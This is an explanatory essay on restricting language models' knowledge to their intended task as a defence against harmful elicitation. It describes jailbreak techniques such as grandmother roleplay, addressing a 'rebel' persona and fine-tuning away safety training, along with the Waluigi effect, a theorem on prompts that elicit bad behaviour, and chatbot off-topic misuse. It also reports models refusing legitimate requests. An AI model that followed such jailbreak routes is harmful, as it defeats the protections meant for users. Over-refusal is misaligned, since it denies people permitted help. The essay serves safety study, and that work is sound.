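# Restricting a language model's knowledge to its intended task as a defence against harmful elicitation

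## What it means to restrict a model to its task

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Most of the models that companies use are general-purpose. The same model can draft a contract, explain photosynthesis and write software, so a business that needs only one of these abilities usually gets the others too. Scoping means limiting a model to its intended task. The limit can apply to what the model answers, so that it refuses requests outside its task, or to what it knows, so that it lacks the knowledge to answer them. Some researchers have proposed limiting knowledge as a defence against harmful elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show knowledge or behaviour it has, through prompting, further training or other means.

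An airline might run an assistant that helps passengers change their flights. The assistant should find seats, explain fare rules and issue new tickets, but it should not explain dangerous chemistry, insult passengers or lie to them about refunds. Its knowledge of chemistry comes from the way developers build the underlying model, not from anything the airline added.

### How the extra knowledge gets in and why it stays

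Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and has the network predict each word or piece of a word from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers also called its weights, to make the next predictions slightly better. A network has to encode some chemistry to predict chemistry textbooks well. The same applies to the arguments, insults and sales pitches that make up much of the internet. Saying that a model "knows" a subject means that its parameters encode enough of the subject to produce correct text about it.

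Fine-tuning trains the pretrained network further on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a predictor of internet text into a model that follows instructions, often by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model towards the kind they prefer. The airline could fine-tune a model again on transcripts from its own service desk. It could also skip training and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

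In refusal training, a developer collects requests that the model should not fulfil, pairs them with polite refusals, and fine-tunes the model until it declines similar requests. The model then declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, but whatever it learned about nerve agents in pretraining is still in its weights. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper explained that fine-tuning supervises a model's behaviour and not its internal knowledge, so a model that declines because it cannot answer scores as well as one that declines although it could. Casper cited several studies from 2022 to 2024 in which fine-tuned models kept most of the internal machinery they had acquired in pretraining, and he compared fine-tuning to putting a thin wrapper around that machinery. He also cited Kotha and colleagues and Shi and colleagues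 (both 2023), who devised ways to extract abilities that fine-tuning had not exercised.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand. In one well-known family, the user asks the model to play a dead grandmother whose bedtime stories included a forbidden recipe. Automated search produces others, including strings of characters that no person would think to type. By the end of 2023, Casper had stopped keeping notes on the jailbreaking papers he knew of because there were too many. He cited Shah and colleagues (2023), who had obtained bomb-making instructions from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

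Someone who can retrain the model needs less ingenuity to get around its safety training. Casper also cited Qi and colleagues (2023), who undid safety training with as few as ten examples and found that fine-tuning on harmless data could damage it too. Anyone can run and retrain an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) still describes such models as vulnerable to tampering that efficiently brings out harmful behaviour. The 2023 attacks were on models that developers have since replaced several times over, so they are poor evidence of how hard a current model is to jailbreak. But developers still pretrain models broadly and add refusals afterwards, which is the practice Casper criticised.

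### Casper's proposal

Casper argued that an advanced model in a high-stakes setting should know what its application needs "and nothing more". A prompt cannot elicit knowledge that a model does not have. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a more general version of the idea called "stunting", which meant limiting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. Casper wrote that many systems need broad abilities but none needs all of them, and he did not intend his proposal as a call to build only very narrow AI. He gave the example of an image generator, which can be useful for nearly everything without being good at making fake pornography of real people.

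Casper distinguished two ways of restricting a model. Whitelist restriction, which he called "passive" scoping, keeps only what the task needs. Blacklist restriction, which he called "active" scoping, removes named subjects or behaviours and keeps the rest. For the airline, a whitelist might cover ordinary language, timetables, fare rules and customer-service etiquette, so the model would lose chemistry, French history and tax law. A blacklist might name only explosives and nerve agents, so the model would keep its French history. The airline needs a full account of what could go wrong to write the blacklist, and that is usually harder to produce than the full account of the job's requirements needed for the whitelist.

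One of Casper's main arguments is that restriction also protects against failures nobody anticipated. Developers can test only for failures they have thought of, and tests will miss some of those. They can miss a trojan, for instance, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If a model has no abilities outside its task, it cannot misuse them through a trojan, a new jailbreak or any other route, foreseen or not. Casper made this argument for scoping in general, but it supports whitelists much better than blacklists, since somebody has to think of a subject before they can ban it. A blacklist helps only with unforeseen routes to a foreseen subject. The argument also doesn't cover misuse of the abilities the task requires. A trojan that made the airline's assistant cancel bookings at random would need no ability beyond cancelling bookings.

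The most direct way to whitelist is to train a model from scratch on only curated text, but Casper saw two problems with this. A model trained on so little text may not be capable enough to adapt to its task, a loss of usefulness he called the safety tax. It may also learn harmful things from text that looks harmless. A commenter on Casper's post, aog, raised a similar concern about removing hazardous subjects. A model might learn to carry out cyberattacks, or to advise on acquiring biological weapons, from ordinary textbooks on computer science and biology. In that case, removing a single document would not remove the knowledge, and aog was unsure how far one could remove it without harming the model's ordinary abilities.

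Legislators have since become concerned about the breadth of these models too. In October 2026 British MPs took evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from senior officials and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then announced a long-term investigation in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes instead of performing one specific task. The MPs want AI to spread through the whole economy, and they warn that open-weight models are difficult to control after release. A public body that adopts such a model for a single service is in much the same position as the airline, because the model has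 many abilities that the service does not need.

### Facts, tendencies and skills

Casper proposed removing more than subject matter. He distinguished facts, such as the ingredients and steps for making a weapon, from dispositions, which are tendencies to behave a certain way whatever the subject, such as dishonesty or manipulation. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that some abilities are neither. GPT-4's knowledge of programming is more than a list of facts, but it still seemed to him possible to remove. Casper agreed and added skills to the post as a third category.

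The distinction between facts, tendencies and skills matters because removing each may require different tools. A fact is comparatively easy to define as a relation between two things (the Eiffel Tower is in Paris), and researchers who edit models directly had mostly worked on facts of this kind. Tendencies are more abstract, and researchers working on them had mostly tried to change a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text. Casper knew of little work on editing skills. So a method that removes a fact from a model is weak evidence that a model can be made to forget how to be rude.

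### Three ways the airline's assistant can go wrong

The airline's head office sees all of the assistant's unwanted outputs as embarrassments, but they depend on quite different things inside the model.

An airline assistant does not need to know how to synthesise dangerous chemicals to move a passenger from the morning flight to the evening one, so in principle that knowledge can be removed without making the assistant worse at its job. Even here, deciding what to remove takes some care. Passengers ask whether they may pack a camping stove or a bottle of bleach, and to answer them the assistant has to know that certain substances are dangerous on an aircraft, but not how to make them.

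Insulting a passenger is the opposite of the courtesy that the airline wanted and the developer trained for. Rudeness is not a separate subject that a developer could remove from the assistant's knowledge, because most insults are made of ordinary words. An assistant trained without any examples of insults would also struggle to understand an angry customer. The airline would like the assistant to understand abuse without tending to produce it.

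Lying about refunds is misuse of knowledge that the task needs. To tell a passenger falsely that a ticket is non-refundable, the assistant draws on the same fare rules it would use to tell the truth. Deleting the rules wouldn't help, because the assistant would then guess, and a wrong guess can cost the passenger as much as a lie. The assistant also needs to understand deception, because some people who ask the airline for refunds will be lying. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Casper's post, wanted models to stop being dishonest "without them losing understanding of what dishonesty or manipulation are", since a model needs that understanding to notice when a user is manipulating it. He treated recognising deceit and practising it as separate but overlapping skills, and found it hard to see how anyone could filter training text to impair the second without impairing the first. Another commenter,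 MiguelDev, went further and doubted that a model taught only harmless things could protect itself from bad actors at all.

The three may therefore need different remedies. Removing knowledge suits the chemistry, but it fits the insults poorly and looks close to useless for the refunds. The airline might do better to let ordinary software decide who gets a refund and have the assistant only pass on the decision.

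### Answers, knowledge and dispositions

Restricting a model can mean limiting what it answers, what it knows or what it is disposed to do, and people who use the phrase do not always make clear which they mean.

Restricting the model's answers is the easiest approach. The airline can instruct the model to discuss only flights, train it to decline everything else, or use a second program to screen out unrelated questions. The model's knowledge of chemistry stays in its weights, so the protection fails if someone gets past the restriction. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues report that models struggle to recognise and reject requests outside an application's intended use, even when trained with some of the methods designed to make them more robust.

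Restricting a model's knowledge means either keeping a subject out of its pretraining text (data filtering) or removing the subject from the trained model (unlearning). A model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry can give the same replies as one that declines to discuss it, so a restriction can appear to have worked when it has not. Casper proposed tests for telling the two apart, using bioterrorism as his example. A restricted model should fail an exam on making pathogens in a normal conversation. It should also fail when the exam is in a language with little text online, when the examiner uses a jailbreak, and after fine-tuning on a small amount of related material. Researchers should not be able to read the missing knowledge from the model's internal states. The model should also be safer than an unrestricted one prompted to pretend ignorance, which Casper considered a low bar.

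His strictest test requires that a restricted model be of little help to a would-be terrorist even when the user pastes the relevant research papers into the conversation. A model with good general reasoning could pass every closed-book exam on the list and still fail this test, because it can work from what it has just read. Removing a subject from the model's weights does not by itself stop users from supplying it in the prompt.

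Researchers also need to measure how much useful ability a model loses when it is restricted. Casper wanted the model to remain a helpful general assistant and to pass a school-level biology exam. In the discussion below the post, he outlined a test using a set of textbooks and matching exams. Researchers would make the model forget one textbook at a time and give it every exam after each removal. Forgetting biotechnology should sharply lower the biotechnology score, but if the mathematics and physics scores also fall, the method has removed too much. He suggested repeating the test for several ways of trying to recover the lost knowledge.

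Restricting a model's dispositions differs from restricting its knowledge, and exams of this kind do not measure dispositions. A model can know insults without using them, and it can be rude or dishonest about a subject it barely knows. The airline's insults and false refund advice are problems of disposition. Developers already train models to be courteous and honest. One hypothesis, the Waluigi effect, is that training a model towards a property makes the opposite easier to elicit.

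## Why training a behaviour may leave its opposite available

The Waluigi effect is named after Waluigi, the scheming counterpart of the good-natured Nintendo character Luigi. Cleo Nardo argued for it in March 2023 in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In Nardo's version, training a model to have a property makes the exact opposite of that property easier to elicit. If she is right, an airline that trains its rebooking assistant to be courteous also makes it easier to get insults from that assistant.

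This claim is stronger than the claim that bad conduct survives training. The case for restricting a model's knowledge depends only on the weaker claim, which has much better support.

### A model as a mixture of characters

Nardo begins with pretraining. A model that predicts internet text well will often give correct answers, because the internet contains them. But the internet also contains myths, lies, novels and jokes, so a likely continuation of "What's brown and sticky?" is "A stick". Nardo describes such a model as a large collection of possible speakers, each with a weight, rather than a single personality. Its prediction for the next word is a weighted average of what they would all write. Each new line of text raises the weight of the speakers who would probably have written it and lowers the weight of the others.

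A system prompt works by shifting the same weights. If it introduces Alice as honest and well informed, the answers usually improve, because characters described that way on the internet are usually right. But novelists write such descriptions too. Nardo expects a prompt that describes Jane as perfectly honest, with an IQ of 9000, to produce worse answers than the one about Alice, because that description resembles bad fiction, where geniuses make stupid mistakes to keep the plot moving. Adding a claim that the story is true would not help, because fiction contains such claims too. The airline's instruction "You are unfailingly courteous" has the same problem, since it could come from a staff manual or from the opening of a comedy about a clerk who is about to lose their temper.

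Nardo's main example is a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt shows him agreeing that croissants are terrible. Bob may sincerely hate croissants, or he may live under a tyranny that polices breakfast and be telling the police what they want to hear. Both Bobs would have said the same things, so the prompt rules out neither, and the model still gives each some probability. She calls the sincere Bob a luigi and the pretender a waluigi.

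Nardo gives several reasons to expect the pretender to have appreciable weight. Rules tend to appear near violations of them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants is a sign that people there discuss pink elephants. Stories pair heroes with villains who have the reverse traits, so a reader who knows the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can partly predict Cruella de Vil. She also argues that describing a character takes a lot of information, because ideas like politeness and deceit are complicated, but reversing a trait takes almost none. Once fine-tuning has picked out a polite, well-informed assistant, a user only has to reverse its traits.

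### Why the switch might stick

Nardo then argued that a long enough conversation should end with only the pretender left in the mixture. A sincere Bob never praises croissants, so one word of praise removes him permanently. Nothing Bob says against croissants can remove the pretender, because the pretender criticises them too. As evidence, she cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which had turned rude in several published conversations and had not, in those she knew of, turned polite again.

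Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a model towards replies that people score highly, was by then the standard way of making chatbots behave. Nardo objects that a good enough pretender gives the same replies as a sincere assistant and gets the same scores, so the scores provide no basis for training the pretender away. She called RLHF "irreparably inadequate" for solving the alignment problem.

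She used the theory to advise jailbreakers to stop trying to trick a well-behaved character into misbehaving, and instead to address the badly behaved character already present, the way secret rebels are addressed in fiction. She told ChatGPT's character that the rebellion had come to free him, and he then said things that OpenAI had tried hard to prevent.

### Where the argument is weak

Commenters on Nardo's essay refuted the claim that the pretender must win. One gave a toy example in which a sincere speaker always writes A, a pretender writes A or B with equal chance, and the speaker is equally likely to be either at the start. Each A doubles the odds that the speaker is sincere, so B becomes steadily less likely. The chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, the same as the initial probability that the speaker was a pretender.

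Part of the argument still holds if the model's memory is limited. A model can read only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window holds ten letters, the pretender's weight cannot fall below 1 in 1,025 however long the run of As, so a B eventually appears. If the pretender then writes nothing but B, the model is stuck with him. Nardo accepted the correction and called her original argument "sloppy". She added that a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word for ever. But by the same arithmetic, a window of a hundred letters lowers the floor to less than one in a million trillion trillion. Current models read far more than a hundred letters, so a passenger asking for a later flight will not talk to one for long enough to see the switch.

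Nardo's account of RLHF drew a different complaint. If a pretender earns the same score as a sincere assistant, training should not change their relative weight. Pretenders also slip more often than sincere characters do, and each slip during training earns a low score. One commenter concluded that training reduces the weight of every pretender roughly in proportion to how often it slips, so the careful ones lose least but none gains. Nardo replied by comparing training to a population of characters in which the trainer kills the ones that misbehave and the rest learn to hide. Another reader objected that training contains no such population, only a single model that changes smoothly.

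The most concrete proposal in the thread was that a network might contain an internal quantity that stays positive throughout training, with good behaviour tied to its positive values. Training would strengthen that tie but never test what happens when the quantity is negative, so a strange prompt that makes it negative might produce reversed behaviour. The commenter who suggested this had tested parts of the idea. A small program trained to balance a pole became incompetent when one of its inputs moved far outside the usual range. Someone pointed out that incompetence is not the opposite of competence. An airline's assistant that produces gibberish under attack is a nuisance, but it isn't showing the reversed behaviour of a waluigi.

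The word "exact" in Nardo's definition is also a problem, because a behaviour may have several opposites or no obvious one. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist preacher or an atheist, and a chatbot that answers every question with the same nonsense phrase has no obvious opposite. At most, a model can learn the opposites that people find intuitive. There is also little reason to expect the effect for a simple property that pretraining text already illustrates. A pretrained model can already write kind or unkind replies on request, so fine-tuning it to be kind saves an attacker no work. Courtesy at a service desk seems to be such a property. The effect is more plausible for an elaborate persona that fine-tuning has built up over many examples, because an attacker can then reverse one trait and keep the rest.

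The observational evidence is thin. Readers reported that Bing sometimes went back to acting as an ordinary assistant, and that ChatGPT usually did unless the user kept pushing. One reader used a prison-break story to get ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car, but it refused the next forbidden request. Others suspected that Microsoft had fine-tuned Bing badly. Nardo also cited Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that several worrying traits became more common with more RLHF, including a stated preference for not being shut down. A critic replied that in the same experiments agreeableness rose and Machiavellianism fell, as the training intended. All of this concerns chatbots from early 2023, and one commenter predicted that the effect would fade once training data contained many conversations with assistants that stay helpful to the end.

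### A theorem about hidden components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture picture into mathematics. They assume that every sentence has a true score for a given behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's behaviour is then the average score of the sentences it produces. They write the model's probability distribution over texts as a weighted sum:

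P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The split assumes very little, since a model learns from many sources and one can always sort them into two groups. The stronger assumptions are about what each group is like.

First, the ill-behaved component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ after any prompt. Second, the two components must remain distinguishable. When both are given sentences sampled from P₋, their predictions for the next sentence must differ, on average over such samples, by more than a fixed number β, however many sentences have come before. Wolf and colleagues measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between a sentence's probability under P₋ and its probability under P₊, taken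 over the sentences that P₋ would write.

Under these conditions they prove that for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the ill-behaved component, P₋, would write. Each sentence adds more than β, on average, to the log odds in favour of P₋. The average total after n sentences is therefore more than βn, so at least one sequence of n sentences must add that much. The odds start at α to 1 − α, but a long enough sequence overcomes this however small α is. Nearly all the weight then lies on P₋, and the model behaves as P₋ does. Because the evidence multiplies with each sentence, the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

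The usual protections lengthen the attack without preventing it. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour forces the attacker to write extra text in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, which the attacker must also outweigh. Drafting n replies and sending the best one adds only log n inside the bracket.

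Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Nobody can extract the true ill-behaved component from a network, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model on disagreeable statements and used it in place of P₋. Text from the copy made the original disagreeable after about three sentences, or about four with a system prompt. From experiments on the Llama family, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20. At β = 20, a single sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million, which explains how a component with so small a weight can dominate within a few sentences. These estimates are rough, and they come from a substitute for the true component and a model that is now old.

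The theorem also covers less than Nardo's essay does. A waluigi behaves well until something sets it off, so it fails the theorem's first condition, that a component's average score be negative after every prompt. The theorem applies to a component that is openly bad but rare. That is still enough to worry the airline, because a passenger who wants to provoke insults doesn't need a component that behaves well at first.

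### Whether training strengthens the opposite

On the theorem alone, training towards courtesy helps a little, because lowering α means the attacker needs a longer prompt. The Waluigi effect would require training to also do something that helps the attacker, and Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this. Their estimate of β was five times higher for the chat version of Llama 2 than for the pretrained version. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer, which lowers α, but also easier to distinguish from the model's usual behaviour, which raises β.

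Under the formula, if β rises fivefold, log(1/α) has to rise at least fivefold before the attacker needs a longer prompt. A component with a weight of one in a hundred would have to shrink to about one in ten billion to leave the attacker no better off. The smaller weight is within the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for α, so we cannot tell from their figures whether RLHF helped or hurt.

A later proof by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, comes closer to Nardo's stronger claim. They also treat a model as a combination of components, but they raise each component's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply the results, whereas Wolf and colleagues add the components' probabilities. Suppose training increases the weight of a benevolent component, Luigi, while the model's overall output stays close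 to what it was. If no other component on Luigi's side loses weight, then some component that pulls against Luigi must gain weight to offset the increase.

The guarantee depends mostly on the requirement that the output stay close to the original. Developers often limit how far fine-tuning may move a model, to protect its other abilities. But an assistant whose output has hardly changed is hardly any ruder, and the guarantee no longer holds once training has changed its conduct a good deal. Lee and colleagues say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are convenient names for directions in a probability model, and that they have not identified such things inside a real network.

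They also prove that, for the same permitted amount of change, bringing out the opposed component and then suppressing it reduces bad outputs more than strengthening Luigi alone. This counts against keeping the model ignorant as a remedy, because a developer who applied the result would show the airline's assistant plenty of rudeness during training.

### The airline's assistant in numbers

Suppose an airline's assistant is a mixture of a courteous clerk and a surly one, and the surly clerk's starting weight, α, is one in a million. A passenger pastes in lines from a made-up transcript in which the airline's agent is vile to customers. The surly clerk is 20 times as likely as the courteous one to produce each line, so by Bayes' rule each line multiplies the odds in favour of the surly clerk by 20.

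The odds start at 0.000001 to 1. After four lines they are 0.16 to 1, a probability of about 14%. The fifth line raises them to 3.2 to 1, or 76%, and the sixth raises them to 64 to 1. Now suppose the developer trains the assistant much harder and makes the surly clerk a million times rarer.

| Hostile lines | α = one in a million | α = one in a trillion | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% | 0 |
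| 4 | 14% | 0.00002% | 0 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.0003% | 0 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.006% | 0 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% | 0 |

With the extra training, the passenger needs about five more lines. The theorem gives nearly the same difference. A factor of 20 corresponds to a β of about 3, and with ε at 0.1 the formula gives 5.8 sentences for the larger α and 10.5 for the smaller, a difference of 4.7. If the assistant drafted 20 replies each time and sent the politest, the passenger would need one more line.

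The last column stays at zero because zero times 20 is zero. Refusal training and RLHF only lower α, and a patient attacker offsets the reduction. Restricting what a model knows is attractive because a prompt cannot amplify a bad component that is missing altogether.

That last step is an inference that goes beyond what Wolf and colleagues prove. They show that a model with a bad component of positive weight is open to attack, but not that a model without one is safe. Their conditions don't constrain how P₊ behaves after a hostile prompt, so a component that is courteous on average could still turn nasty when a user asks it to play a part. So α = 0 protects the airline only if the courteous clerk stays courteous whatever the passenger types.

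An ordinary language model also cannot have an α of exactly zero. Its final step gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability above zero, so every text of limited length has one too, and one can always split off a tiny component that writes only insults. A developer can realistically aim for an α so small that the prompt needed to elicit insults is longer than the user can send, and the airline can help by capping the length of conversations. In the table, a five-line limit makes the one-in-a-trillion assistant quite safe, but the one-in-a-million assistant would still do more harm than good.

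### Which components a developer can remove

Whether a restriction can bring α close enough to zero depends on what the component consists of. For dangerous chemistry, where the component is something like "text by a person who can make a nerve agent", the prospects look reasonable. If the model never learned the reactions, it is about as likely to produce a correct synthesis as any other string of plausible chemical words. The attack in the theorem is also much less useful here, because it requires feeding the model sentences that the bad component would write, and someone who can write pages of accurate nerve-agent chemistry does not need the model to explain it. A user can still paste in a textbook, and a capable model may work out missing facts from the ones it kept. But deleting knowledge of a subject the task doesn't involve at least aims to reduce the right quantity, α.

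The refund lie is at the other extreme, because it needs the same fare rules as an honest answer. "This ticket is non-refundable" is false only when it doesn't match the passenger's booking, and the assistant has to say it to every passenger whose ticket can't be refunded. A developer therefore can't push the probability of that sentence towards zero without breaking the product.

Restricting a model's knowledge would only partly prevent insults. A developer could keep the cruder vocabulary out of the training text, which would rule out some of the worst replies. But the assistant would still be able to write "I'm sorry about the delay, it wasn't your fault", and it would need only two small changes to write "I'm not sorry about the delay, it was your fault".

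There is a more general way to see the problem. Suppose the assistant can write replies of many kinds and can also judge whether a given reply is rude. Bayes' rule then yields a rude assistant:

P(reply, given that it is rude) ∝ P(reply) × P(rude, given the reply)

The first factor on the right is the ability to write replies, and the second is the ability to recognise rudeness. The crudest way to combine them is to generate a thousand replies and keep the one that the assistant itself judges to be the nastiest. The airline wants both abilities because the assistant has to deal with angry customers. Similarly, a model that can spot a false refund claim can tell which statements about a ticket would be false, which is what it would need to know to lie about the ticket.

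This argument shows that the model has what it needs to produce the opposite behaviour, but not that a passenger can elicit it. Passengers usually cannot make the airline's servers generate a thousand drafts and pick the worst. A prompt asking for the opposite of good service might elicit it in one step, or might fail because the model is so strongly disposed to courtesy. The airline could also use a small separate program to read abusive messages and pass on a neutral summary, so that the model writing the replies would never need to understand insults. This would help limit that model's vocabulary, but it could still form negations with the word "not".

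Training on whole transcripts makes the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. A model that learns to predict both sides of service-desk conversations learns to write the furious passenger as well as the patient clerk. In Nardo's terms, this adds a rude speaker to the mixture, and a user only has to get the model to answer as the passenger instead of the clerk. A developer can train on the clerk's half alone, but a whitelist that admits service transcripts into pretraining also admits the passengers' insults.

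Some experimental evidence suggests that models can recombine traits in this way. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a method in which the developer prompts for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows less of it later without the prompt. In one toy experiment, all the training replies were in capitalised Spanish. The resulting model wrote lower-case Spanish if the training prompts had asked for capitals, and capitalised English if they had asked for Spanish, although no training reply had shown either combination. This is only modest evidence that a model can compose the opposite of a trained behaviour, because the model had presumably seen both combinations in pretraining. Testing the whitelist idea would require a model that had never seen the combination at any stage.

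Commenters on Nardo's essay had already asked whether developers could get rid of waluigis by cleaning the training data. One proposed leaving out fiction, and another proposed removing everything with a deceitful character, real or invented, including spy novels. A third replied that real life has waluigis too, so the pattern would survive in news and history. The second commenter then recognised that a model trained without examples of deceit would be easy to deceive. In the commenter's example, the model helps to kill a population because someone tells it that they all want to die. The airline's model would likewise pay bereavement claims that customers had made up.

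## Experiments that restrict what a model answers and leave its knowledge in place

Most companies that want a chatbot to keep to one subject write a system prompt that describes the job and asks the model to decline everything else. By April 2026, people on social media had shown Amazon's customer service bot writing code for the Fibonacci sequence and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The trade magazine CIO reproduced this misuse for its article *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). Nik Kale, a security specialist, told the magazine that a system prompt is the AI equivalent of a velvet rope. The company usually pays for the tokens its chatbot uses, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Kale estimated that a normal support exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a short program easily uses more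 than 2,000.

A similar story about the restaurant chain Chipotle is harder to confirm, though a restaurant bot that writes code would do little harm. In March, CX Foundation (2026) reported that the company's bot had answered coding questions and that Chipotle had since fixed it. Chipotle told CIO that the viral screenshot was fake and that its bot could not write code. In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that one developer had worked out how to send requests to the same bot from outside, another had connected it to a programming tool, and Chipotle had then changed its product to stop them, which is hard to reconcile with the company's denial.

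### How often models leave their topic

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) take such answers more seriously in *OffTopicEval*, arguing that if a model can't refuse an obviously off-topic question, its operator can't trust it with subtler rules. To measure the problem, they wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should handle and what it must refuse, with examples of both.

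Every assistant then received on-topic questions, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked, and 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Lei and colleagues also had a Llama model rewrite the exam questions to look like requests the assistant was meant to handle. For example, a passenger might tell the airline's assistant that the rebooking form won't let her continue until she answers a question about acids.

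They tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Answers on-topic questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
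| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Mistral had the best overall score of the open-weight models, but it refused a quarter of the legitimate questions. The best closed models, which their developers have since replaced, did well on all three measures, but their scores apply only to the disguises tested. Lei and colleagues got both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question by rewriting it further.

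Models were also more likely to answer an off-topic question after they had already answered one. As a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions and 68.9% of disguised ones. After it answered one disguised question, those rates fell to 53.0% and 2.8%. This fits the view that a model is a mixture of characters, since a transcript in which the assistant has already gone off topic is evidence for a character who does so. Mistral kept refusing plain questions after an off-topic answer, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%.

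Lei and colleagues added a line after the user's message telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. This worked well on some models. Llama 3.3, for example, refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of the on-topic ones. But the same line reduced the share of on-topic questions answered from 74% to 37% for Gemma 3 (27B) and from 97% to 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

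A more recent test found the same trade-off. *System 1 agents* (2026) compares a new design for assistants, intended to run fast and locally, with assistants built on large language models. The test included 1,645 requests that an assistant could fulfil by calling a software function and 307 that were out of scope. The new assistants declined 87% to 94.5% of the out-of-scope requests and failed to act on at most 3.3% of the valid ones. Four of the language-model set-ups declined as often, but three of them failed to act on 14% to 37% of the valid requests. For an airline, failing to act on that many valid requests would probably be worse than answering a few out-of-scope ones.

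### Training a model to decline

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested whether training restricts a model better than instructions do. They start with a model f whose parameters are θ, some queries that it should accept, and some that it should reject. A detector g gives a reply 0 if the model answered and 1 if it declined. The task is to find a change to the parameters, Δ, for which

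g(f_θ+Δ(query)) is on average as low as possible for queries to accept, and as high as possible for queries to reject.

They also want the answers to accepted queries to stay good, and they score those answers separately on a scale from 0 to 1. The definition doesn't depend on what the model knows.

The queries came mostly from a public collection of language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, summarising news, continuing a dialogue or working out the result of a described function. In a typical experiment, the model had to accept one kind of task and reject several others, with 2,048 training examples to accept and 2,048 to reject. Yunis and colleagues then tested it on kinds of request that were absent from the training examples. This last test matters most for the airline, which cannot list everything passengers might ask.

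They compared six methods on three small open-weight models, Mistral 7B, IBM's Granite 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

- A system prompt told the model to answer only the permitted kinds of request. All the other methods used this prompt too.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give the correct answer to permitted requests and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the rest.
- Direct preference optimisation, a form of preference learning, used pairs of replies and trained the model to favour one over the other. For off-topic requests the refusal was the favoured reply.
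- A probe, which is a small separate network, read the model's activations and decided whether to let the request through. The model itself stayed as it was.
- Circuit breakers changed how the model represents off-topic requests internally.
- The last method applied supervised fine-tuning and then circuit breakers.

### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues (2024) designed circuit breakers to stop models from producing dangerous text, and Yunis and colleagues adapted them to off-topic requests. Each layer of a network represents the preceding text as long lists of numbers. Each list defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and later layers use the arrow's direction to determine what the model writes. Training with circuit breakers leaves the arrows for permitted requests unchanged and turns the arrows for other requests until they are at right angles to their original directions.

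It does this by minimising two penalties. If r is the representation in the original model and r′ the one in the retrained model, the penalties are

‖r − r′‖² for a permitted request, and max(0, cos(r, r′)) for a request to reject.

The first penalty, for permitted requests, is the squared distance between the arrows, so any movement makes it positive. The second, for off-topic requests, uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the original arrow is (3, 4). For an off-topic request, turning it to (4, 3) gives a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and almost the full penalty, while turning it to (4, −3) gives a cosine of 0 and no penalty. For a permitted request, even the small move to (4, 3) gives a penalty of 2.

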